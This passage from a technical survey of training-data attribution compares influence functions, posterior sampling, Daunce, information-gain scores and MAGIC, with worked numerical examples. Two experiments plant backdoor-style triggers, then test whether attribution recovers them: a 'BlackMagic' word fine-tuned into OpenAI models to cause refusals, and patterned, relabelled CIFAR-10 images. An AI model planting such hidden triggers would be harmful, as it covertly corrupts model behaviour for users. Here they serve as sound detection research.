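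The number of draws limits how small an influence one can detect. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues used four chains of 100 draws. Even if all 400 draws were independent, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. Among 47,500 unrelated training images, the highest correlation with a query would be about 0.2 by chance. Successive draws in a chain are correlated, so the actual noise is larger.

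### Temperature and localization strength

Damping an influence function adds a penalty on distance from the trained weights, and the local posterior contains the same penalty. If β = 1, θ* is a minimum and the local posterior is approximately normal, its covariance matrix is (H_tot + γI)⁻¹. The leading term of the Bayesian influence is then

$$-\nabla f(z_q, \theta^*)^{\top}(H_{\mathrm{tot}} + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

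which is the damped influence function with γ as the damping. For other temperatures, the equivalent damping on the Hessian of the average loss is γ/(βN).

With a classical influence function one can at least ask how close the damped version is to the undamped one. Here β and γ are part of the definition, and changing them changes the quantity being estimated. The one-parameter model makes this easy to see. Its local posterior has variance V = 1/(βn + γ), and the score is −a_i a_j V − V²/2. With n = 10 and a_j = 2, two training points get these scores:

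| β | γ | V | Score if a_i = 1 | Score if a_i = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.205 | +0.035 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | −0.101 | +0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.1 |

Raising γ to 10 roughly halves both scores. Lowering β to 0.1 reverses the sign of the second score. The training point with that score pulls w away from z_j, which is harmful, but it also narrows the posterior, and this benefit outweighs the harm when the posterior is wide.

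Something similar may happen with real images. Kreer and colleagues compared their method with EK-FAC on Inception-v1, an image classifier, and the two methods often picked the same or similar training images. But for a picture of a lemon, oranges had a helpful influence under the local posterior and a harmful one under EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both results may be right at different scales, since oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another. They have not yet tested this by varying β and γ systematically.

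The settings in their experiments varied widely. The CIFAR-10 comparison used βN = 200 and γ = 10,000, which gives a damping of 50, while the EK-FAC scores in the same comparison had a damping factor of 10⁻⁸. In any direction where the curvature of the average loss is far below 50, the penalty dominates and the leading term is close to Grad-Dot, the dot product of the gradients. The Pythia-2.8B examples used βN = 2,000 and γ = 7,000, which gives a damping of 3.5. The language experiments also sampled only some of the weights, usually those of the attention layers.

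Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose β and γ. Tuning them against retrained models is possible for small networks, but someone who can do that much retraining has less need of the method.

### Time and memory

EK-FAC first fits its approximation to the Hessian and can then reuse it for any number of queries. The local posterior needs no fitting, but every draw requires a forward pass over all the training examples and queries of interest. In the table, n is the number of training examples scored, q the number of queries, d the number of weights, S the number of draws, and N_fit the number of examples used for fitting. Each layer has d_in inputs and d_out outputs.

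| | Local posterior | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting time | None | N_fit × d, plus d_in³ + d_out³ for each layer |
| Scoring time | S × (n + q) × d | n × q × d |
| Additional memory | S × (n + q) recorded losses | d_in² + d_out² for each layer |
| Layers covered | Any differentiable layer | Linear and convolutional layers |

The scoring time for EK-FAC assumes that the training gradients are recomputed for every query. Batching queries avoids much of this work, so the table can make EK-FAC look slower than it is.

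On a CIFAR-10 classifier with about two million weights, EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling, but sampling was faster on larger models. Kreer and colleagues used 2,000 draws to score 400 training texts against 18 queries on Pythia models of different sizes. For the largest models, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory.

Most of that difference came from fitting EK-FAC, which favours sampling when there are only 18 queries. They fitted EK-FAC on a million texts and used its most memory-saving settings, which move part of the work to the CPU. They did not retrain models at this scale, so the comparison measures speed but not accuracy. EK-FAC also worked well with its default settings, while the sampler needs tuning, which can take longer than the scoring.

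Sampling also takes a lot of compute when there are many training examples. With 2,000 draws, the model has to process every scored text 2,000 times, whereas pretraining often uses each text only once. This is manageable for a few hundred selected texts but not for a whole pretraining corpus. Methods that search a whole corpus instead store a compressed gradient for every text. One of them, TrackStar, needs up to 87 terabytes of storage.

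### Perturbed models instead of posterior samples

*Daunce* computes the same kind of covariance over fine-tuned copies of a model. Each copy starts from the trained weights θ₀ and uses a random subset of the data. The method draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 for each example in the subset, then trains the copy to minimise the average of

$$L(z_i, \theta) - L(z_i, \theta_0) - 2u_i\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta_0)^{\top}(\theta - \theta_0)$$

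If every 2u_i were exactly 1, the last term would cancel the slope of the loss at θ₀ and the copy would stay there. Random departures from 1 move it slightly. Ignoring the random subsets and approximating the loss by a quadratic, the movement is

$$\theta - \theta_0 \approx H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(2u_i - 1)\,\nabla L(z_i, \theta_0)$$

Let F be the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ over the training examples, and let v be the variance of 2u_i − 1. Across copies, the weights then have covariance matrix (v/N)H⁻¹FH⁻¹. If F equals H, this simplifies to (v/N)H⁻¹, which is proportional to the covariance of an approximately normal posterior. The covariance of two losses is therefore proportional to the classical influence. The published derivation sets v to 1. For these random numbers v is actually 1/3, but the difference only rescales the scores. F and H are roughly equal when the likelihood describes the data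 correctly. When they differ, perturbed copies and posterior samples estimate different quantities, even for small perturbations.

With 200 copies of a small CIFAR-10 classifier, *Daunce* reached an LDS similar to EK-FAC's and higher than that of TRAK without an ensemble. As with the local posterior, correlations can replace covariances. In a direct comparison, correlations gave an LDS of 0.130 and covariances 0.124. In another test, which varied the number of copies, the fitted LDS curve levels off at about 0.16 and gets within 5% of that limit by about 35 copies. The analysis by Vary and colleagues predicts such a limit.

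Two larger tests compared *Daunce* with LoGra, which uses compressed gradients, by removing each method's highest-scoring examples from the fine-tuning data and retraining the model. The first test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics examples. Removing between 500 and 3,000 examples chosen by *Daunce* consistently made the model get more previously correct answers wrong than removing LoGra's choices. The second test fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 instruction-following examples. LoGra did slightly better when 5,000 examples were removed and worse when more were removed. Both tests used 100 perturbed copies, which took little compute because each one trained a small LoRA adapter for only 30 steps.

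The experiments on OpenAI's models used a simpler procedure because outsiders cannot see the gradients. It drops the random gradient term and fine-tunes each copy on a random subset through OpenAI's public interface. Where fine-tuning is unavailable, it adjusts a prompt instead. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 of which had the word "BlackMagic" in them and a refusal as the answer. When the trigger word made a model refuse, the top-scoring training examples included ones with the trigger. This was an easy test, since a text search for the trigger word would also have found those examples.

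### Influence that changes during training

An influence score computed at the end of training can miss an example that mattered only earlier. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, therefore compute local Bayesian influence at a series of checkpoints. If the model has not yet seen an example at a given checkpoint, the score describes the effect of introducing it.

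Their theory concerns moments when a model switches between two kinds of solution, U and V. Suppose the posterior gives them probabilities π_U and π_V. Write μ for the average loss on an example under one of the solutions. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of two losses into

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L_j) = \pi_U \mathrm{Cov}_U + \pi_V \mathrm{Cov}_V + \pi_U \pi_V(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})$$

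The last term is largest when the two solutions are equally probable. Suppose the covariance within each solution is −0.01, and moving from U to V lowers the average loss on one example by 0.6 and on the other by 0.5. When V has probability 0.01, the total covariance is about −0.007, so the examples slightly harm each other. When U and V are equally probable, the covariance is +0.065, so the examples help each other. Influence can therefore change sign and peak during a transition, especially for examples on which the two solutions differ most.

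This argument needs a posterior that covers both solutions, but the local posterior stays near one checkpoint. The argument also describes Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that there is still a theoretical gap between Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

They tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Later it interfered, because the network was learning to distinguish mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog and comparing losses throughout training showed a similar pattern. The published curves use the sampler settings that correlated best with retraining, which makes this agreement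 weaker evidence. An analytical calculation and damped influence functions also showed influence changing over time, so the effect does not depend on the Bayesian method.

A further experiment removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. The effect on the cat was largest around epoch 6,000, when the estimated influence peaked. The effect on the sparrow peaked earlier.

Lee and colleagues also tracked how groups of tokens influenced one another during the training of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. Opening and closing brackets helped each other early in training and later interfered with each other. Another group was tokens that complete a repeated pattern, such as B after A when "A B" has already appeared in the text. Language models develop attention components called induction heads that predict such repeats. The influence of these tokens on one another began to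 strengthen after about 128 training steps and peaked around step 30,000.

One experiment tested whether the timing of extra weight on repeated-pattern tokens matters. It trained a model with 3 million weights several times, multiplying the loss on those tokens by four during a different 500-step window in each run. Increasing the loss at steps 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500, when influence between these tokens was strengthening quickly, made induction heads form sooner. The earliest windows delayed induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming, and a window starting at step 2,000 made little difference. All the runs had the same starting weights and data order, so timing explains the differences between them, but the critical steps could fall elsewhere with another seed.

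These changes also affect how to read a total score for the whole of training, such as the one from unrolled differentiation. An example that helps early and harms later can have a total near zero. The total may correctly predict the effect of removing the example from the entire run, but it does not show the two large effects, which matter to someone planning the order of the data.

Changing the weight of selected examples doesn't always have such visible effects. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open language models and used EK-FAC to select examples that should affect how often the models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour much more, so an example can be useful for intervention even when changing its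 weight does little.

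## Influence as information about a prediction

A posterior also describes how uncertain a prediction is, so one can credit a training example with the uncertainty it removes. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek develop this idea in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which grows as a distribution spreads out. If f_* is the model's output on the query, the information loss of a subset S of the training set D is the rise in entropy that results from withholding S:

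$$\mathrm{IL}(S) = H[f_* \mid D \setminus S] - H[f_* \mid D]$$

This definition scores subsets directly. Influence functions usually score a subset by adding up the scores of its members, so two nearly identical photographs both count in full even if the second adds almost no new information.

### A Gaussian process built from gradients

A finished network gives one definite output for each input, which leaves no entropy to measure. Tailor and colleagues therefore build a simpler probabilistic model, a surrogate, around the trained weights θ*. Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output on input x. For small changes in the weights, the output is approximately

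$$f(x, \theta) \approx f(x, \theta^*) + g(x)^{\top}(\theta - \theta^*)$$

If the weight changes have independent standard normal priors, the surrogate's outputs on any set of inputs are jointly normal, so the surrogate is a Gaussian process. The covariance between two outputs is the kernel k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′), so inputs with similar gradients have strongly correlated outputs.

The surrogate treats each training label as a measurement of the output with noise of variance σ². After training on S, the variance at the query is

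$$v_*(S) = k_{**} - k_{S*}^{\top}(K_S + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_{S*}$$

where k_** is the query's kernel value with itself, k_{S*} lists its kernel values with the examples in S, and K_S holds the kernel values between those examples. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the information loss is a log ratio of variances:

$$\mathrm{IL}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{v_*(D \setminus S)}{v_*(D)}$$

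This formula contains no labels, although they affect the score indirectly by shaping the trained weights. Tailor and colleagues see this as an advantage, because mislabelled examples often dominate influence rankings without explaining much. But it also means that correcting a wrong label would not change the score if the gradients stayed the same. *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how far removing an example moves the weights or predictions of a linearised network. These scores depend on labels, and mislabelled examples tended to score higher.

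For a single example z_m, the information loss becomes

$$\mathrm{IL}(z_m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{c^2}{v_*(D)\,(\sigma^2 - v_m)}\right)$$

where v_m is the surrogate's variance at z_m after training on all the data, and c is the covariance between the outputs on z_m and on the query. The Bayesian influence function is also a covariance, but between losses, and its sign separates helpful examples from harmful ones. Squaring c removes the sign. A high information loss therefore shows that an example constrains the prediction, which may be towards the right answer or the wrong one.

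### Information gain and near-duplicates

Information loss is awkward to compute because it conditions on nearly the whole training set. Tailor and colleagues therefore also use information gain, which is the fall in entropy from training on S alone:

$$\mathrm{IG}(S) = H[f_*] - H[f_* \mid S] = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{k_{**}}{v_*(S)}$$

Finding the best subset would mean checking every combination, so they build it greedily. If A is the set chosen so far, the next example is the one that maximises

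$$\frac{c_A(x)^2}{\sigma^2 + v_A(x)}$$

Here c_A(x) is the covariance between the outputs on x and on the query after training on A, and v_A(x) is the variance at x. Once A contains a photograph, a near-duplicate of it has little remaining covariance with the query and gets a low score.

Suppose a training set has three examples with gradients a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.99, 0, 0.14) and c = (0, 1, 0), and the query's gradient is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Examples a and b are near-duplicates. The table gives the gain from training on each subset alone and the loss from withholding it, in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The last two columns are in thousandths of a nat.

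| Subset | Gain, σ² = 0.1 | Loss, σ² = 0.1 | Gain, σ² = 100 | Loss, σ² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44 | 0.22 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| b | 0.42 | 0.16 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| a and b | 0.47 | 1.16 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| a and c | 1.20 | 0.94 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| b and c | 1.14 | 0.92 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

With σ² = 0.1, ranking examples by their separate gains selects a and b, for a joint gain of 0.47. The greedy rule also selects a first, but b would then add only 0.03, so the rule selects c instead, and the joint gain is 1.20.

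Information loss gives a different answer. Withholding a alone has little effect because b provides almost the same information, so the most damaging pair to remove is a and b. The greedy rule for information loss misses this pair because it starts with c, which has the largest loss on its own, and then adds a. One of the duplicates is enough when choosing a small training set, but removing their effect requires finding both.

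The two measures agree when the noise is large. Tailor and colleagues prove that, for a fixed subset size and growing σ², both approach

$$\frac{1}{2k_{**}\sigma^2}\sum_{i \in S} k_{i*}^2$$

This justifies using information gain as a substitute, but each example now adds its own term regardless of what else S contains. The noise level that makes the two measures agree therefore also removes the protection against counting duplicates twice, and both measures rank the near-duplicates higher in the last two columns.

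Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, where they use this kind of greedy rule to choose texts for briefly fine-tuning a language model before it answers a prompt. When a prompt asks for Michael Jordan's age and number of children, ordinary similarity search returns two texts about his age, while the greedy rule returns one about each. Raising the noise setting shifts the selection from diversity towards relevance to the prompt. Their uncertainty estimates also predicted how much fine-tuning would help, which is some evidence that such a surrogate reflects real properties of the network.

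### How good the greedy choice is

Tailor and colleagues also prefer information gain because they take it to be submodular, meaning that an example adds at least as much to a set as to any larger set containing it. If a submodular measure also never falls as the set grows, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

But information gain about a single prediction is not submodular in general, as the example with three points shows. Example c adds 0.20 nats on its own and 0.76 after a. It reduces the variance by about 0.33 both times, but entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance, so the same reduction gives more information when less variance remains. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar Gaussian counterexample and treats submodularity as an assumption. *Unifying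 Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) explains more generally that expected information gain about a model's parameters is submodular, while gain about its predictions usually is not.

*Transductive Active Learning* gives a weaker guarantee, replacing 1 − 1/e with 1 − e^(−κ), where κ measures how close the objective is to being submodular. If κ is 0.3, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least about 26% of the best value. It may do much better in practice, and in the example it finds the best pair.

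### Searching a large training set

Tailor and colleagues compress the gradients as TRAK does, to 4,096 numbers per example for the image datasets. This takes one pass through the training data, and every query can reuse the compressed gradients.

Dropping the variance v_A(x) from the greedy rule gives a further approximation, which is accurate when that variance is small compared with σ². Each step then looks for the training example whose compressed gradient has the largest squared dot product with a residual, the part of the query's gradient that the chosen examples do not yet explain. Vector databases can do this search quickly without comparing the residual to every example. Because the squared dot product ignores sign, the search uses both the residual and its negative.

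### Removal, retrieval and selection

Tailor and colleagues first tested whether removing the selected examples changes predictions. They used a small network trained on a quarter of Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT fine-tuned on RTE (judging whether one text follows from another). For each of 100 correctly classified test examples (50 for RTE), each method selected training examples from that example's class. They then deleted the selected examples, retrained the model and checked whether it misclassified the test example.

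On Fashion-MNIST, deleting images chosen using the information scores caused more errors than deleting those chosen by any other method, at each of six deletion sizes from 50 to 300 images. On CIFAR-10, with 200 to 1,200 images deleted, the information scores outperformed TRAK only narrowly. On RTE, EK-FAC influence performed best for smaller deletions.

The comparison somewhat favours the information scores. Tailor and colleagues tuned σ² on held-out queries, but they set EK-FAC's damping by a standard rule and ran TRAK without its usual ensemble. They also retrained with the original starting weights and data order. Once a query failed at one deletion size, they counted it as failing at all larger sizes, so each query had up to six chances to fail. Some failures may be due to unstable training rather than the deleted examples.

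In the second test, Tailor and colleagues planted examples in the CIFAR-10 training set by adding small black-and-white patterns to 1% of the images and changing those images' labels to the next class. Each original class had its own pattern and 50 altered images. The task was to find the 50 training images that had the same pattern as a given test image. The table gives the share of those 50 that appeared among each method's top 50 choices.

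| Method | Recall at 50 |
|---|---|
| Information loss | 1.000 |
| Feature similarity | 0.985 |
| Information gain | 0.974 |
| EK-FAC influence | 0.058 |
| Random choice | 0.011 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.010 |
| TRAK | 0.009 |

Feature similarity compares activations in the network's last hidden layer and doesn't estimate uncertainty, yet it found nearly all the planted images. The result is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty is the right basis for attribution. A more likely explanation for the large gap is that EK-FAC, Grad-Dot and TRAK give less weight to training examples that the model already fits well, while information loss and feature similarity don't depend on the size of the error. The model probably fits the planted images well, since the pattern changed its predictions almost every time.

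The search was also easier than finding 50 images among 50,000. Random choice found 1.1% of them, but it would have found only about 0.1% if the search had covered all 50,000. The higher rate fits a search within a single class of about 5,000 images.

In the third test, each method chose a small part of CIFAR-10 to train a new model on. The methods used 500 test images as queries, and Tailor and colleagues measured the new model's accuracy on the remaining test images. With 1% of the training set, accuracy was 35.3% for information gain, 30.8% for random choice, 23.2% for EK-FAC influence and 15.7% for TRAK. With 2%, it was 44.2% for information gain and 40.8% for random choice.

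The older methods did worse largely because they chose too many images from some classes. Requiring equal numbers from each class improved them substantially, but information gain still did better. Information loss did poorly, as expected, since it is designed to find examples whose removal does damage. These results support using information gain to choose varied training data. They are weaker evidence about attribution, because a useful training set need not contain the examples that caused a particular prediction.

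### Leave-one-out distinguishability

*Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used Gaussian processes to measure a broader change. It defines leave-one-out distinguishability as the statistical distance between a model's output distributions when it is trained with and without an example. These distributions come from the randomness of training. Variance and Wasserstein influence also compare distributions this way. Ye and colleagues mainly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily one can tell samples of one distribution from samples of the other.

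If the output on a query has mean μ and variance v without the example, and mean μ′ and variance v′ with it, the KL divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{v'}{v} - 1 + \frac{v}{v'} + \frac{(\mu - \mu')^2}{v'}\right)$$

The first three terms depend on the ratio of variances, as information loss does. The last term measures the shift in the mean prediction, which depends on the labels. Suppose adding an example lowers the variance from 1 to 0.5. If the mean stays the same, the divergence is 0.15 and the information loss is 0.35. If the mean also moves by 1, the divergence rises to 1.15 while the information loss stays at 0.35. The divergence is never negative, so, like information loss, it does not separate helpful from harmful examples.

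Ye and colleagues focused mainly on privacy, where the spread matters as much as the mean. In a membership inference attack, someone observes a model's output and guesses whether a particular example was in its training data. Using Gaussian processes trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found examples that barely moved the mean prediction but were easy to detect. The KL divergence tracked attack success more consistently than the shift in the mean did.

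Ye and colleagues' Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, so it does not depend on one trained model. When they compared it with retraining fully connected networks, the predicted mean shift matched the actual effect of removing an image on that image's own prediction better than influence functions or TracIn did. The calculation took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 100 hours. This is encouraging, but an example's effect on itself is usually much larger than its effect on other queries. They also acknowledge that trained networks perform differently from the corresponding Gaussian processes, which mostly capture the early stages of training.

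Tailor and colleagues' surrogate comes closer to the features that a trained network uses, but it depends on a single set of weights. Another seed would give different gradients and possibly a different ranking. Their experiments show that the rankings can be useful, but do not test whether withholding the chosen examples makes retrained models disagree more about the query. Even if the surrogate is accurate, this disagreement may not increase, because withholding data can widen the posterior without making retrained models differ, as in the linear regression discussed earlier.

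## Fixing the randomness and explaining one model

Tailor and colleagues' surrogate depends on one set of weights, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what training usually does. But Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want to know why the one model they deployed gave a strange answer, not how models trained with other seeds would have answered. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) similarly objects that scores based on retraining cannot assess what an example contributed to a specific model.

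### Single-model attribution

Give each training example i a data weight w_i that multiplies its loss during training, so that 1 keeps the example and 0 removes it. Let f(w, ξ) be the measurement after training with data weights w and seed ξ, and let f̂(w) be an attribution method's prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom's split of the expected squared error, described earlier, is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w, \xi))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}_\xi[f(w, \xi)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\xi\big[f(w, \xi)\big]$$

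Only the first part depends on the attribution method. In the invented example with five seeds, the losses without the training example average 0.422, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. A method that predicted this average perfectly would still miss a typical run by about 0.01, which is roughly five times the average effect of removing the training example.

Single-model attribution fixes the randomness ξ, which removes the variance and makes a perfect prediction possible in principle. It is also harder than predicting the expected effect, because the expected effect does not determine what happens in any one run.

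### Differentiating through a whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, approximates f by a straight line around the full dataset:

$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}, \xi) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

Here **1** means every data weight is 1. Removing a set of examples changes the prediction by minus the sum of their derivatives. MAGIC computes these derivatives exactly by unrolled differentiation. It works backward through training, so one pass covers every training example but only one query.

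Let s_t be the state of training at step t, meaning the model's weights and any running averages that the optimiser keeps. Each step computes s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w). The backward pass works as follows:

1. At the end of training, compute Δ_T, the derivative of the measurement with respect to the final state.
2. Go back one step, restore the state s_t and its batch, and record Δ_{t+1}·∂h_t/∂w. This is the effect that the data weights had through that step.
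3. Compute Δ_t = Δ_{t+1}·∂h_t/∂s_t, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.
4. Add up the recorded effects.

Restoring the states in reverse order is difficult because saving all of them takes too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves only a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. For a run of 1,000 steps, one could save every hundredth state, rerun the last hundred steps while saving every tenth state, and then rerun the last ten steps while saving every state. The computer holds about 30 states at a time and repeats each step only a few times. This works only if training is deterministic, because a rerun must reproduce the original states.

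For one query, the whole calculation takes three to five times as long as training the model. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But each further query needs its own backward pass, so 1,000 queries would take about 250 hours, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work across queries.

### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

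Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the data and retraining with the same seed. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on instructions with LoRA, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which TRAK and EK-FAC got wrong by orders of magnitude.

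Part of this gap may come from the choice of target. The retrained models share the original seed, so a method does better on this test if it predicts how this run departs from the average. Averaged TRAK scores estimate only the average, so they would do worse here even if they estimated it perfectly.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the result in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, compared with 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.387 for SOURCE, the approximate form of unrolled differentiation from Bae, Lin and colleagues. They also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on text related to biosecurity and used MAGIC to score each token. Filtering out the top-scoring 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while filtering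 out a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

Accuracy falls as more data is removed, because the linear approximation holds only near the full dataset. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds on CIFAR-10 and found that MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 after removing 1% of the images and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 whether 1% or 5% of the data was removed. Fine-tuning may respond more smoothly to the data than training from scratch.

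Chen, Ilyas and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for many queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can handle any weighted combination of queries. They measured well-chosen combinations and estimated each query's scores from the results. With 100 backward passes for 500 queries, the LDS was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories. A fifth of the backward passes gave about half the accuracy, so the computation per query remains a limitation.

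### Errors from the wrong optimiser

Most methods that trace an example's effect through a training run use approximations that MAGIC avoids. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of these methods into those caused by mismatches with the real training set-up, by approximations in the attribution method, and by numerical effects such as rounding. They found that the numerical effects were small.

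Some mismatches are easy to fix. A training log records the batches and the learning rate at each step, so an attribution method can use the real ones. The optimiser is harder to account for. Many attribution formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most modern models train with AdamW, which uses running averages of past gradients and their squares to compute each update. Removing an example changes both averages, which affects later updates in addition to the example's effect on the weights. The squares also make the update a nonlinear function of the gradient.

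Deng and colleagues derived a formula that tracks changes in the weights and both averages. It takes about three times the computation and working memory of the SGD formula. To test it, they left one example out of one update, kept the later batches the same, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predictions. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for each setting.

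| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
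| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser helped everywhere, and for GPT-2 it turned a weak ranking into a useful one. It was not enough at high learning rates. At 10⁻³, the convolutional network's correlation rose sixfold, but only to 0.09. The high correlations on MNIST at 10⁻⁵ are also less impressive than they look, because AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so in under 100 steps hardly any weight moves by more than 0.001.

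The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training. For examples used in the last few steps, the ranking was nearly perfect at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. Deng and colleagues attribute the error to the linear approximation, but their method also replaces the Hessian with products of gradients, which may contribute. They did not test MAGIC, which uses the exact derivative for the real optimiser, so its only sources of error are the linear approximation and numerical problems.

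### A fact about a procedure or about a model

The main question is whether an example's influence is a property of a training procedure or of a particular model. Both kinds of influence can be well defined, and they can differ greatly. In the invented case with five seeds, the training example lowers the query loss by 0.019 for seed 1 but by only 0.002 on average.

Someone choosing data for the next run needs scores averaged over seeds, because that run will have a new seed. A score from one finished run can be a poor guide. Even with the seed fixed, a small change to the training recipe can change which examples matter. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in four runs that differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping, and the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09.

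Results for whole categories of data were more stable. Lee and colleagues trained their models on web text and four kinds of arithmetic text. Worked examples and simple facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Because a category in both groups could help or hurt overall, they also deleted each category and continued training with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems in any run, compared with an average of 148 after random deletions.

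If the seed-1 model is in use and someone disputes an answer it gave, however, the relevant effect is 0.019, because the task is to explain that model's output. Reporting 0.002 would wrongly suggest that the example hardly mattered in that model. Similarly, the average risk on a road can help to decide whether to rebuild it without explaining why a particular car crashed.

Data selection can also concern a single model that is still being trained. Its seed and current weights are already fixed, so the relevant effect is the one on this run, not the average over other runs. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples during training by their predicted effect on the validation loss a few steps ahead, and trained only on the best. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more approximation error. In their MNIST experiments, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning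 rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴.

Auditors may ask about the training procedure, such as whether a developer's data tends to produce biased models, or about one particular model, such as whether a certain document led to a certain answer. Outside auditors will often be unable to answer the second kind of question with MAGIC. As Quirke and colleagues note, MAGIC needs states from during training, and developers of open models such as Llama release only the final weights. In that case, outsiders can use it only on fine-tuning they have done themselves.

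### Stating the target before the estimator

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* generalises this point. Before choosing an estimator, researchers should specify what they are perturbing, what happens to the later data, and which result they are measuring. What happens to the later data matters when a model's behaviour affects the data it receives, as in reinforcement learning. Researchers can either replay the recorded data without the example or let the changed learner collect new data.

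Suppose a film recommender shows a new film once and gets a lucky click. It then shows the film 100 more times and gets 20 clicks, matching the film's true click rate of 20%. If we delete the first click and replay the rest, the estimate moves from 21/101, or 20.8%, to exactly 20%, so the click looks slightly harmful. But if we delete the click and let the recommender collect new data, it might never show the film again and keep a default guess of, say, 5%, in which case the click was very helpful.

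*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that the two answers can have opposite signs even when the learner makes only two choices between two options. More replays do not solve the problem in general, because even knowing exactly how the learner would respond to every possible fixed record does not show which records the changed learner would produce. If the learner keeps choosing every option with reasonable probability, the gap shrinks in proportion to the square of the learning rate, so replay can be a good approximation when learning is slow.

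The same framework suggests a middle option between explaining one run and averaging over all runs. We can fix everything up to the point where the model is trained on the example, then average over the randomness that follows. The attribution then describes the effect of a training step that actually happened, without depending on the particular random events later in that run.

### What removal means when the seed is fixed

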